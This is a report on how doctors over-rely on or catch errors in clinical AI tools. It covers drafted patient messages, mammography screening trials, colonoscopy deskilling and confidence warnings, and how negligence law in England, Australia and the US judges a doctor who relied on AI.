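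Other differences probably make automation bias look worse in experiments than it is in practice. A doctor given a written case cannot go back to the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a colleague, and no one is harmed if the answer is wrong. The errors may also differ. Researchers choose which advice to falsify, while real software may fail mostly on scans that doctors also find difficult, and those errors would be harder to catch. It is therefore unclear whether experiments overstate or understate the problem.

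Some researchers have tried to simulate clinical work more closely. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated intensive care unit, and a researcher playing the nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs for six patients with sepsis. An AI gave them recommendations, which were sometimes unsafe. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken advice given while doctors were still questioning the patient, and found a sign of overreliance. It notes that most randomised trials of chatbots for diagnosis have used written cases or similarly structured tasks.

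*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined notes from real consultations. The researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and took this as strong evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted its text. This finding is weaker evidence about automation bias than about wholesale copying, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The researchers did not plant errors in the consultations to see whether the doctors caught them.

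Records from ordinary practice have the reverse problem, because they are realistic but the right answer is uncertain. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as an American hospital system introduced software for detecting lung clots. When the software reported a clot, the radiologists agreed 84% of the time. They rejected 30% of these reports at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was better than they had thought, which would mean less automation neglect, or they may have started checking less carefully, which would mean more automation bias. The software may also have improved. For this kind of reason, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust and acceptance often fail to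 capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

When the software reported no clot, the radiologists who looked at the scans agreed 97% of the time. In the other 3% they disagreed, though they were not necessarily right. Calling the radiologist in the missed-clot case could therefore have led to a different conclusion.

In the same records, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the software reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. An experiment measures the average effect of wrong advice on a group, which can be large even if the advice did not affect some of the doctors at all. Whether automation bias explains the emergency doctor's decision depends on what that doctor would have done without the software. The doctor's record on similar patients before the hospital installed the software would be better evidence of that than any of these experiments.

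## How well human review works in daily practice, and what improves it

Hospitals ask doctors to check AI output so that fewer errors reach patients. Whether this works depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the doctor corrects, and how often the doctor changes a correct output to a wrong one. If the software is accurate enough, even a careful doctor can add more errors than they remove.

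### When checking reduces errors

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the doctor's catch rate and *o* the wrong-override rate. Two kinds of error remain after the review. The doctor misses a share 1 − *c* of the software's errors, which comes to *e*(1 − *c*) of all outputs. The doctor also spoils a share *o* of the correct outputs, which adds (1 − *e*)*o*. Together:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

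The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from any study:

| Software's error rate | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 1.95% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 1.59% |

The doctor is equally good in the second and third rows, but the software is better in the third. It makes so few errors there that the doctor introduces more than they catch, so patients would do better with the software alone.

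Review lowers the error rate only if it removes more errors than it adds:

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*o*

Dividing both sides by *c*(1 − *e*) gives *e*/(1 − *e*) > *o*/*c*. The left side shrinks as the software improves, while the right side depends only on the doctor. A doctor who catches 40% of errors and spoils 1% of correct outputs stops helping once the software's error rate falls below about 2.4%. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a doctor who spoils 1% of correct outputs would have to catch more than 99% of errors to improve the results.

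The radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment do badly on the same test. Given their catch and override rates, the inexperienced readers would improve on the software only if it were wrong more than half the time, and the very experienced readers only if it were wrong more than 28% of the time. But they were choosing between several categories of suspicion, so even a small difference of opinion counted as an error. Wrong overrides are probably much rarer when the reader only has to decide whether a clot is present.

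The formula also counts every error equally, which can be misleading. Suppose software passes 7,000 scans as clear, but one in seventy, or 100 scans, contains a clot. A doctor with a 40% catch rate and a 1% wrong-override rate finds 40 of the clots and raises 69 false alarms. Errors rise from 100 to 129, yet 40 patients get treatment that could save their lives. The review is well worth having if a false alarm leads only to a second look by a radiologist, but it is harder to justify if each one puts a healthy person on blood thinners for months.

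### Drafted messages and notes

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check one of the most common kinds of AI output, draft replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 simulated messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians had edited out the errors before "sending" the replies. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%.

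The study is small, and these figures cover only the faulty drafts, so they do not show how often physicians made a good draft worse. More than one in five drafts contained deliberately inserted errors, which may have kept the physicians more alert than usual.

In practice, physicians may also have less time. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds each. Many of those messages need no reply, but the average still leaves little time to check a draft against the patient's record.

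Hospitals usually introduce AI-drafted replies to patients to save time, but careful review takes up the time saved. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that, in research at NYU, drafts shortened a reply by about 20 seconds. A doctor could easily spend longer than that looking up one test result to verify a draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in drafts may make editing slower than writing from scratch. That study compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations between primary care physicians and 10,105 patients. Sarah Preum, one of its senior researchers, concluded that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". If so, doctors who only skim a draft for anything that sounds wrong will miss its worst errors.

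Many doctors avoid the problem by ignoring the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of them. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so it also gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other pilots, and doctors almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it. Frequent editing does not prove that doctors catch errors, because the drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies and some of the edits may only have shortened them.

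Good measurements of the errors that doctors leave in AI scribe notes are harder to find. HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), guidance from a health regulator in New South Wales, warns that scribes can invent information, mishear medicine names and confuse symptoms, but it gives no error rates. It tells doctors to check the record every time, as the boards also require, and to consider changing their schedules to make time for this.

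A low error rate per statement can still produce many faulty notes. Suppose a note contains 50 statements and an AI scribe gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. About 40% of notes would then contain at least one error. If the doctor caught 40% of the errors and introduced none, about 26% of notes would still contain at least one. Most errors would be harmless, but a doctor cannot know in advance whether a note has a harmless error, such as the wrong occupation, or a dangerous one, such as a mistake about a penicillin allergy.

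Omissions from a note are probably harder to catch than false statements. A doctor reading "no known allergies" may remember that the patient mentioned one. If the note doesn't mention allergies, nothing on the page prompts the memory. The doctor could listen to the recording, but that would take as long as the consultation.

### Rare errors and long lists

Human review is especially hard when almost every case is normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of breast cancer. Software that sorts the images by risk can make the problem worse. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 women whom the AI had rated low-risk (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial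 intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). At 50 examinations an hour, the speed the researchers assumed, a radiologist would read such images for about 100 hours to find one cancer.

People who expect to find little tend to demand stronger evidence before they report something. Lång and colleagues designed their trial partly around this idea. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an image was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

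If doctors respond to the software's errors in the same way, their catch rate will fall as the software improves. In the illustrative example, if the software's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the catch rate drops from 40% to 20%, the final error rate is 1.79%, compared with 1.59% if the catch rate had stayed at 40%. The wrong-override rate might also fall as doctors come to trust the software, which would offset some of the loss. A hospital therefore cannot assume that its doctors' performance, as measured when the software was installed, will be the same after an upgrade.

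### Colonoscopy after AI exposure

Review also depends on a skill that doctors may lose. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the live video, and it can help a great deal while it is on. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites one randomised trial in which the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

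Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely, covering 1,443 procedures by 19 endoscopists. The share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If using AI caused the fall, doctors who work with the software most of the time become worse at finding what it misses.

The study was observational, however, so it cannot establish the cause. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The patients may have changed, the endoscopists may have become busier, or the clinics may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas and examined the others without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and says the evidence does not show how large or lasting such effects are.

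A later Norwegian trial did not confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
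|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they were using it. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before having it. But the estimate for the experienced group is too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Budzyń's study. Three of the six experienced endoscopists found fewer polyps than before, and three found more. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and that group also had two years to improve through ordinary practice.

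Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the software away, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it for other patients. Pedersen's group suggests that any loss may be temporary, which would fit a change in habits better than a loss of ability. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when detection software was on. A doctor who gets used to searching less with AI might do the same the next day without it. Even a temporary effect matters to a hospital where the software sometimes fails or is available in only some of the rooms.

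### Why the MASAI trial went well

The best evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, which randomised more than 105,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Its main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. These matter because screening may have missed them. Finding more cancers at screening is weaker evidence of benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm.

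*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a correct all-clear. AI reduced the number of readings by about 44%, because most images needed only one radiologist.

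ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the first result as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses. That is too strong, because the difference could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to no more than 20% extra interval cancers, so it passed, though not by much. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is better supported.

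This workflow differed from the emergency doctor's in the missed-clot case. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A person looked at every image, and the AI mainly served to identify where a second reader would be most useful. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist read the images first without the marks and then with them. Below 8, the radiologist saw no marks, which limited the number of false leads.

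The readers were also well qualified to disagree with the AI. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had over five years' experience in breast imaging, and those with two years or less could not read alone from the AI's single-reading list. The readers could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. Lång and colleagues told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, the radiologists recalled only 39% of those in this category, so they did not simply defer to the software.

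Lång and colleagues gave radiologists the AI's risk score before they looked at the image, hoping it would bias them in a useful direction. Because the rate of false alarms did not change, the researchers concluded that the AI had caused no harmful automation bias. That conclusion was premature, since the rate of false alarms does not count cancers that the AI scored low and the radiologist then missed. The interval cancers in the final results are a better test, and they are reassuring.

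The earlier results also show what human review added. These are the figures for the first 39,690 women whom the AI scored:

| AI risk score | Women | Recalled for more tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

If a score of 1 to 7 counts as a negative AI result, the radiologists corrected the AI six times and wrongly overrode it 253 times. By the simple formula, review of these images did far more harm than good. But the errors are not equally serious, because the 253 women had an anxious wait and some further tests, while six others had a cancer found sooner. Some of the recalls happened because a woman had reported a lump, which was information the AI did not have. The catch rate cannot be calculated without a count of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed in this group.

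MASAI compared one radiologist and AI against two radiologists, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. The study shows that this combination can match or beat a good existing service, but not how much the radiologists contributed to the result. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, said the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI, according to ecancer. The results also come from one country, one AI system and one reading centre. In 2023, Lång and colleagues warned that proof of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time.

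### Training and explanations

Training is the easiest safeguard to require, but it does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower with flawed advice than with good advice. They might have done even worse without the course, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

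Explaining the AI's advice to doctors has had mixed results. In Jabbour's experiment, highlighting the parts of an X-ray behind a prediction did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. Written explanations may do better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several formats on 101 radiologists, who each reviewed 20 real cases. Accuracy improved most when the AI set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of alternative diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

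A likely reason is that a doctor can check a step in an argument. If the AI's argument is that a shadow is probably an infection because the patient has a fever, and the patient has no fever, the mistake is obvious. A highlighted patch on an X-ray gives the doctor no such step to check, and a list of plausible diagnoses may look thorough even if the right one is missing.

### Warning lights built from other AI models

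A confidence display shows doctors which outputs to check more closely. Qazi and colleagues tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into the advice for three of the cases.

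One group of physicians saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a traffic-light and numerical rating for each piece of advice. The rating was the average of assessments by three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Veeva). The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

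This trial provides some of the more direct evidence that a safeguard can help doctors who are using flawed advice, but the benefit could plausibly be anywhere from trivial to substantial. The trial also does not show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light was responsible. The improvement is about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the group's earlier trial, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants, so they cannot show that the nudge recovers half the loss.

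The warning can be wrong in two ways. A red light on correct advice may persuade the doctor to reject it, which raises the wrong-override rate. A green light on wrong advice is probably more dangerous, because the doctor has two apparently separate reasons to believe it. The 7.6-point gain is an overall figure, so it does not measure how physicians did in either situation.

An invented example shows how much the accuracy of a traffic-light warning could matter. Suppose a doctor catches 40% of errors with no light, 70% when the light is red and 20% when it is green. If the light turns red for 90% of the errors, the overall catch rate rises to 65%. If it turns red for only 40% of them, the catch rate is 40%, the same as with no light. Below that, the doctor catches fewer errors than with no light, even though the light still flags some of them correctly.

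The trial may have made the warning look more reliable than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers inserted the errors rather than using ones ChatGPT had made. One of the three models that checked the advice, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as the model that gave it, and would be more likely to miss that model's own errors. The other two may make some of the same errors, since developers train their models on much of the same material. A better test would use errors the software makes on its own, and report the physicians' results separately for cases where the light was correct and cases where it was wrong.

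### Making the doctor decide first

If seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors defer to it, they could record their own opinion beforehand. In the research described by Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when the AI's explanation came first. An explanation may therefore mislead doctors who haven't yet formed an opinion, though it may help those who already have one to compare it with.

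MASAI used a weaker version, because its radiologists knew the risk score from the start. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stronger version in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its risk score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI's result could therefore add a suspicion but could not lead a radiologist to drop one. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

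Deciding before seeing the AI's answer takes time, and it doesn't help when the doctor cannot form an opinion, as with an emergency doctor who cannot read a chest CT. It could also make doctors more likely to reject correct AI advice, because those who have committed themselves in writing may be reluctant to change their minds. A hospital that adopts this safeguard should therefore track how often doctors wrongly override the AI as well as how often they catch its errors.

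Requiring doctors to justify their decisions has less direct support. The flight-simulator studies found less automation bias among people who expected to account for their accuracy, but a text box that a doctor fills in 40 times a day is a much weaker prompt. Software that asks for a reason only when the doctor disagrees with the AI would favour agreement, as the FSMB's guidance does. That would probably reduce wrong overrides, but would also reduce the catch rate. Asking for a reason every time avoids this, but doctors may paste in the same sentence. It might be more useful to ask what the doctor looked at apart from the AI's output, because doctors would find it awkward to answer "nothing".

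### Second readers and planted errors

Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which two radiologists found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. The gain from a second reader depends on how the two resolve their disagreements. Suppose two doctors independently check software that is wrong 5% of the time, and each catches 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. If either can overrule the software, together they catch 64% of its errors but wrongly change nearly 2% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 3.69%, only slightly lower than the 3.95% with one doctor. If they discuss each proposed change, and the discussion stops half of the wrong ones without losing any of the right ones, the rate falls to about 2.7%.

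Even this depends on the doctors making their mistakes independently, which is less likely if both have seen the AI's answer or the second knows what the first decided. In the Swedish region that hosted MASAI, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's assessment. In ScreenTrustCAD's arrangement, the radiologists don't see the AI's result, but a hospital has to pay for two full human readings to get the benefit.

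Hospitals can measure how well their doctors review AI output by planting errors, much as Biro's group did in its simulation. A hospital might add a few altered drafts or old scans with known missed clots to the doctors' usual worklist and record how many they catch. It would need a reliable way to withdraw each one before it affected a patient. Planted errors might also keep doctors more alert by making errors less rare, but a trial would need to test this.

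Such an audit measures a department more reliably than an individual doctor. If a doctor catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%, so it would be unfair to rank or discipline doctors on this result. Pooling the results of 20 doctors would give a much more precise figure. The hospital would also have to sample the changes that doctors make to correct outputs. If doctors wrongly overrode 1% of correct outputs, the hospital would need to examine about 1,000 correct outputs to find ten wrong overrides.

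## How negligence law judges a doctor who relied on AI

Hospitals can measure how often their doctors miss AI errors, but a negligence claim concerns one patient and one decision. To win compensation from the emergency doctor for the missed clot, the patient would have to prove four things:

- **Duty.** The doctor owed the patient a duty of care.
- **Breach.** The doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care.
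- **Causation.** The breach caused the harm.
- **Damage.** The patient suffered harm for which courts award compensation.

The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not. Duty and damage are easy to prove here. A doctor who treats someone in an emergency department owes them a duty of care, and Usback (2025) explains in *When Machines Malpractice* that in Australia this duty persists whether or not the doctor used decision support. The clot later harmed the patient, so there is damage. If the patient had come back the next morning and recovered fully, there would be little to claim, even though the doctor's conduct was the same. The main dispute would be about breach and causation.

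### The standard of care in three countries

A doctor is not negligent just because a decision turned out badly. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), liability in English law depends on whether the doctor's choice was reasonable, not on whether it was right. Australian and American courts take the same view, but the three countries differ over how much say the medical profession has in what counts as reasonable.

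In England, the leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints to control the convulsions. Doctors disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a judge can reject a practice that respectable doctors defend.

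Judges seldom do so, but one did in *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a case that resembles the missed clot. A family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital for tests. Berz cites the case to show that a court may find it illogical to skip an available test when harm is unlikely but would be serious.

American malpractice law varies from state to state. Traditionally, a physician must "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) call this test the customary standard in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Some states now ask instead what a reasonable physician would have done, so a jury can find that a common practice was careless. Under both tests, each side usually calls medical experts, and if the case reaches a jury, the jury chooses between them.

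In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that courts, not the medical profession, set the standard of care. A surgeon had operated on a woman's bad eye without telling her of a risk, about 1 in 14,000, of losing the sight in her good one. She became almost completely blind. Other surgeons testified that they would not have mentioned the risk either, but the court held that professional practice is only evidence of the standard. It also held that doctors must warn patients of material risks, meaning those a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

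A decade later, the Australian states restored some of the profession's influence. Under section 5O of New South Wales's Civil Liability Act 2002, professionals are not liable if they acted in a way that was "widely accepted in Australia by peer professional opinion as competent professional practice". A court can disregard that opinion only if it finds the opinion irrational. In *Dobler v Halverson* (2007), the state's Court of Appeal treated the section as a defence, so the doctor has to prove that the practice was widely accepted. The other states have similar provisions. Section 5P of the New South Wales Act excludes warnings about the risk of injury or death, to which *Rogers v Whitaker* still applies.

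### Did the emergency doctor breach the standard?

In all three countries, the court would normally compare the doctor with a competent emergency doctor, not a radiologist. If a competent emergency doctor could not have recognised the clot on the images, missing it was not a breach. The patient would have a stronger claim over the discharge. Usback suggests that the key issue is whether a competent doctor would have found the AI's error by looking more closely or getting a second opinion. If no reasonable clinician could have detected the error, the doctor may not be negligent. In this case, a trained reader could have seen the clot, and one was on call.

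In England, the doctor would need experts to testify that responsible emergency doctors send patients home on the software's reading alone. Even then, the judge could ask whether those experts had weighed the risk of a fatal clot against the effort of a phone call. In New South Wales, the doctor would have to prove that the practice was widely accepted, which is difficult while professional norms on AI are still developing. An American doctor in a state that relies on custom would have much the same problem, because there is no custom yet.

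The doctor would have a stronger defence if the hospital had a written protocol, approved by its radiologists, that allowed low-risk patients to leave after a negative AI reading. English judges increasingly rely on clinical guidelines. According to Berz, following a guideline is usually strong evidence of reasonable practice, unless the guideline is flawed. Without such a protocol, the doctor probably breached the standard of care in all three countries.

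The patient might also complain about what the doctor didn't tell them. Suppose the doctor said only that the scan was clear, when no human had read it and one in seventy such readings was wrong. That chance is 200 times the risk in *Rogers v Whitaker*, although not every missed clot causes harm. English law has also required doctors to disclose material risks since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Both cases concerned the risks of a procedure, so a court would have to extend them to the risk of relying on an unconfirmed reading. Even then, the patient would have to show that they would have waited for the radiologist had they known.

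### Would a phone call have prevented the harm?

To prove causation, the patient must show that if the doctor had phoned, the radiologist would probably have read the scan in time and seen the clot, and treatment would probably have prevented the harm. The claim fails if any of these steps was unlikely.

*Bolitho* itself was decided on this kind of question. A nurse called a doctor to see a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble, but the doctor did not come, and the boy later suffered a cardiac arrest. The hospital admitted that her failure to come was a breach of duty. The family still lost, because the doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway, the one step that could have saved him, and the judge accepted expert evidence that this decision would have been reasonable. Similarly, if the radiologist would probably have missed the clot too, the emergency doctor's failure to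 call made no difference.

The effect of treatment can also decide the case. Suppose 30 out of 100 patients sent home with a clot like this one suffer serious harm, and prompt treatment would reduce the number to 10. Treatment would have spared 20 of the 30 who were harmed, so any one of them can say that the delay probably caused the harm. If treatment would reduce the number only to 20, it would have spared 10 of the 30, and on these figures each of them would lose the case. The highest courts in England and Australia have refused to compensate patients for losing a less-than-even chance of a better result, in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) and *Tabet v Gett* (2010). Some American states allow such compensation.

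Writers on AI and liability often worry more about how to establish what caused an error. A systematic review, *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, warns that courts cannot easily do this if nobody can explain how the software reached its result. A law firm's analysis, *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, adds that several parties may have contributed to the error. These are serious obstacles to suing a developer, but they matter less in a claim against the doctor. The patient has to show that a competent doctor would have had the scan checked and that the check would have prevented the harm, but doesn't have to explain why the software missed the clot.

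### Following or rejecting the advice

AI advice can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or reject it. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) published the first well-known legal analysis of these combinations in a short JAMA article, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Following correct advice or rejecting wrong advice normally does the patient no harm, so the patient has no claim. The doctor risks liability by following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice.

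In those two situations, according to Price and his colleagues, liability depends mainly on whether the doctor gave standard care. Suppose an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose five times the usual one. A doctor who gives that dose and harms the patient risks liability because the treatment was non-standard. A doctor who gives the usual dose is fairly safe from liability, even if the AI was right that the patient needed more. HealthExec, summarising the article, says that doctors also face a higher risk if they reject an AI's recommendation of standard care for something more personalised.

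The last column of the table is a projection, since no court has yet had to apply it.

| What the doctor does | Exposure now | Exposure if AI use becomes standard practice |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | Normally none, because the decision does no harm | The same |
| Follows wrong advice | High if the treatment was non-standard or a competent doctor would have checked; otherwise low | Lower, unless there were signs that the advice was wrong |
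| Rejects correct advice | High if the advice was for standard care; otherwise low | Higher, unless the doctor had a good reason |
| Rejects wrong advice | Normally none, because the decision does no harm | The same |

According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and his colleagues concluded that the "safest" way to use AI under current law was to confirm what the doctor already intended to do. They saw this as a problem because software that only confirms the doctor's plan cannot improve it.

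Their scheme fits treatment better than diagnosis, because a dose can be standard or non-standard but a reading such as "no pulmonary embolism" cannot. For a diagnosis, the court has to consider whether the doctor reached it the way competent doctors do. The emergency doctor followed wrong advice and omitted the step of having someone qualified read the scan.

### When doctors may have to use AI

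*Augmentation or erosion?* says that using AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. In England, failing to use it may soon become negligent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the statement concluded that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it, as well as for using it negligently. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement does not bind any court.

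Lawyers disagree about when that point comes. In 2019 the American law professor Michael Froomkin and his co-authors predicted that malpractice law would require doctors to use a machine for some kinds of diagnosis once it was demonstrably better than they were. But Berz argues that better average results are not enough, partly because they can hide systematic harm to minority groups. She thinks doctors have a duty to use or follow AI only if a responsible institution has endorsed the tool and they have enough information to judge both the tool in general and the particular output.

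Her position protects doctors from having to follow software's advice when they cannot evaluate it. But a hospital could also spare its doctors the duty by never endorsing a tool, however good the evidence for it. The patient would then have to argue that the hospital was negligent in not adopting it.

The different tests could also lead the law in the three countries to change at different speeds. Where the standard is custom, doctors who don't use AI are safe from liability for that choice until most of their colleagues use it. An English judge could act earlier by holding under *Bolitho* that doctors no longer had a logical reason not to use it. Price and his colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

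For the emergency doctor, the details of any new standard would matter more than whether one existed. Hospitals might all adopt clot-detection software and still require a radiologist to confirm every negative reading before discharge. The doctor would then have breached the standard by discharging the patient without that confirmation, despite using AI as required.

### Choosing or using a tool badly

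Doctors can also be negligent for using a tool they shouldn't have used for that patient, even if they had no reason to doubt its output in that case. Price and his colleagues advised doctors to learn which situations a tool applies to and how much confidence it deserves, according to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*.

The clearest case of negligence is using a tool outside its intended purpose. Suppose the hospital in the missed-clot example had triage software that only raises alerts, and the doctor took the lack of an alert as an all-clear. The patient's lawyer could read the jury the product information, which would contradict that use. Such use isn't always negligent, since doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes when the evidence supports it. But the doctor would need similar evidence to justify relying on the software this way, and couldn't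 justify it by convenience alone.

Negligence is harder to prove when the claim is that a doctor used a tool on an unsuitable population. AI may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, point out that this makes it difficult to show that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient. If the developer never tested the clot software on pregnant women and says so, a doctor who relies on it for a pregnant patient has been warned. If the developer tested it on pregnant women, found it less accurate and did not disclose this, the doctor has a good defence.

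If a tool has not been validated, it matters who chose it. An emergency doctor who uses software the hospital installed can usually assume somebody competent has tested it, but a family doctor who bought an app for her own practice cannot. Berz would place more of the burden of justifying a tool on those who design, approve and endorse it, but leave the doctor responsible for its use at the bedside.

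A doctor who carelessly chose a tool is liable for that choice only if it also caused the harm. Suppose the doctor used the clot software on a pregnant patient without any evidence that it worked in pregnancy, and it missed her clot because the images were blurred, which could happen with any patient. A tool tested on pregnant women would probably have missed the clot too. The careless choice therefore made no difference, and the patient would have to base her claim on something else, such as the failure to get the blurred scan checked.

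### What the records can prove

A malpractice case can take years to reach trial, and by then the doctor may not remember the patient. The notes may be the only evidence of what the doctor was thinking. If they read "AI negative, discharged", the patient's lawyer will say that the doctor only read the screen. A note of an unanswered call to the radiologist at 21:40 would give the doctor a much better answer. The FSMB expects doctors to have a reason for their decision beyond the AI's output, and Daniel Sokol, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, advises them to record that reason whether they accept or reject the recommendation.

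A good note cannot make an unreasonable decision reasonable, but it does help against hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who studied malpractice suits. He observed that once even jurors can see an abnormality that someone has pointed out, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A note made before anyone knew about the clot can show how the case looked at the time.

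Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. This record helps a doctor who followed the AI's advice and hurts one who rejected a correct warning without writing down why. Glenn Cohen, one of Price's co-authors, said in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) that no defence lawyer would want a jury to hear a physician admit to ignoring several alerts that could have saved the patient.

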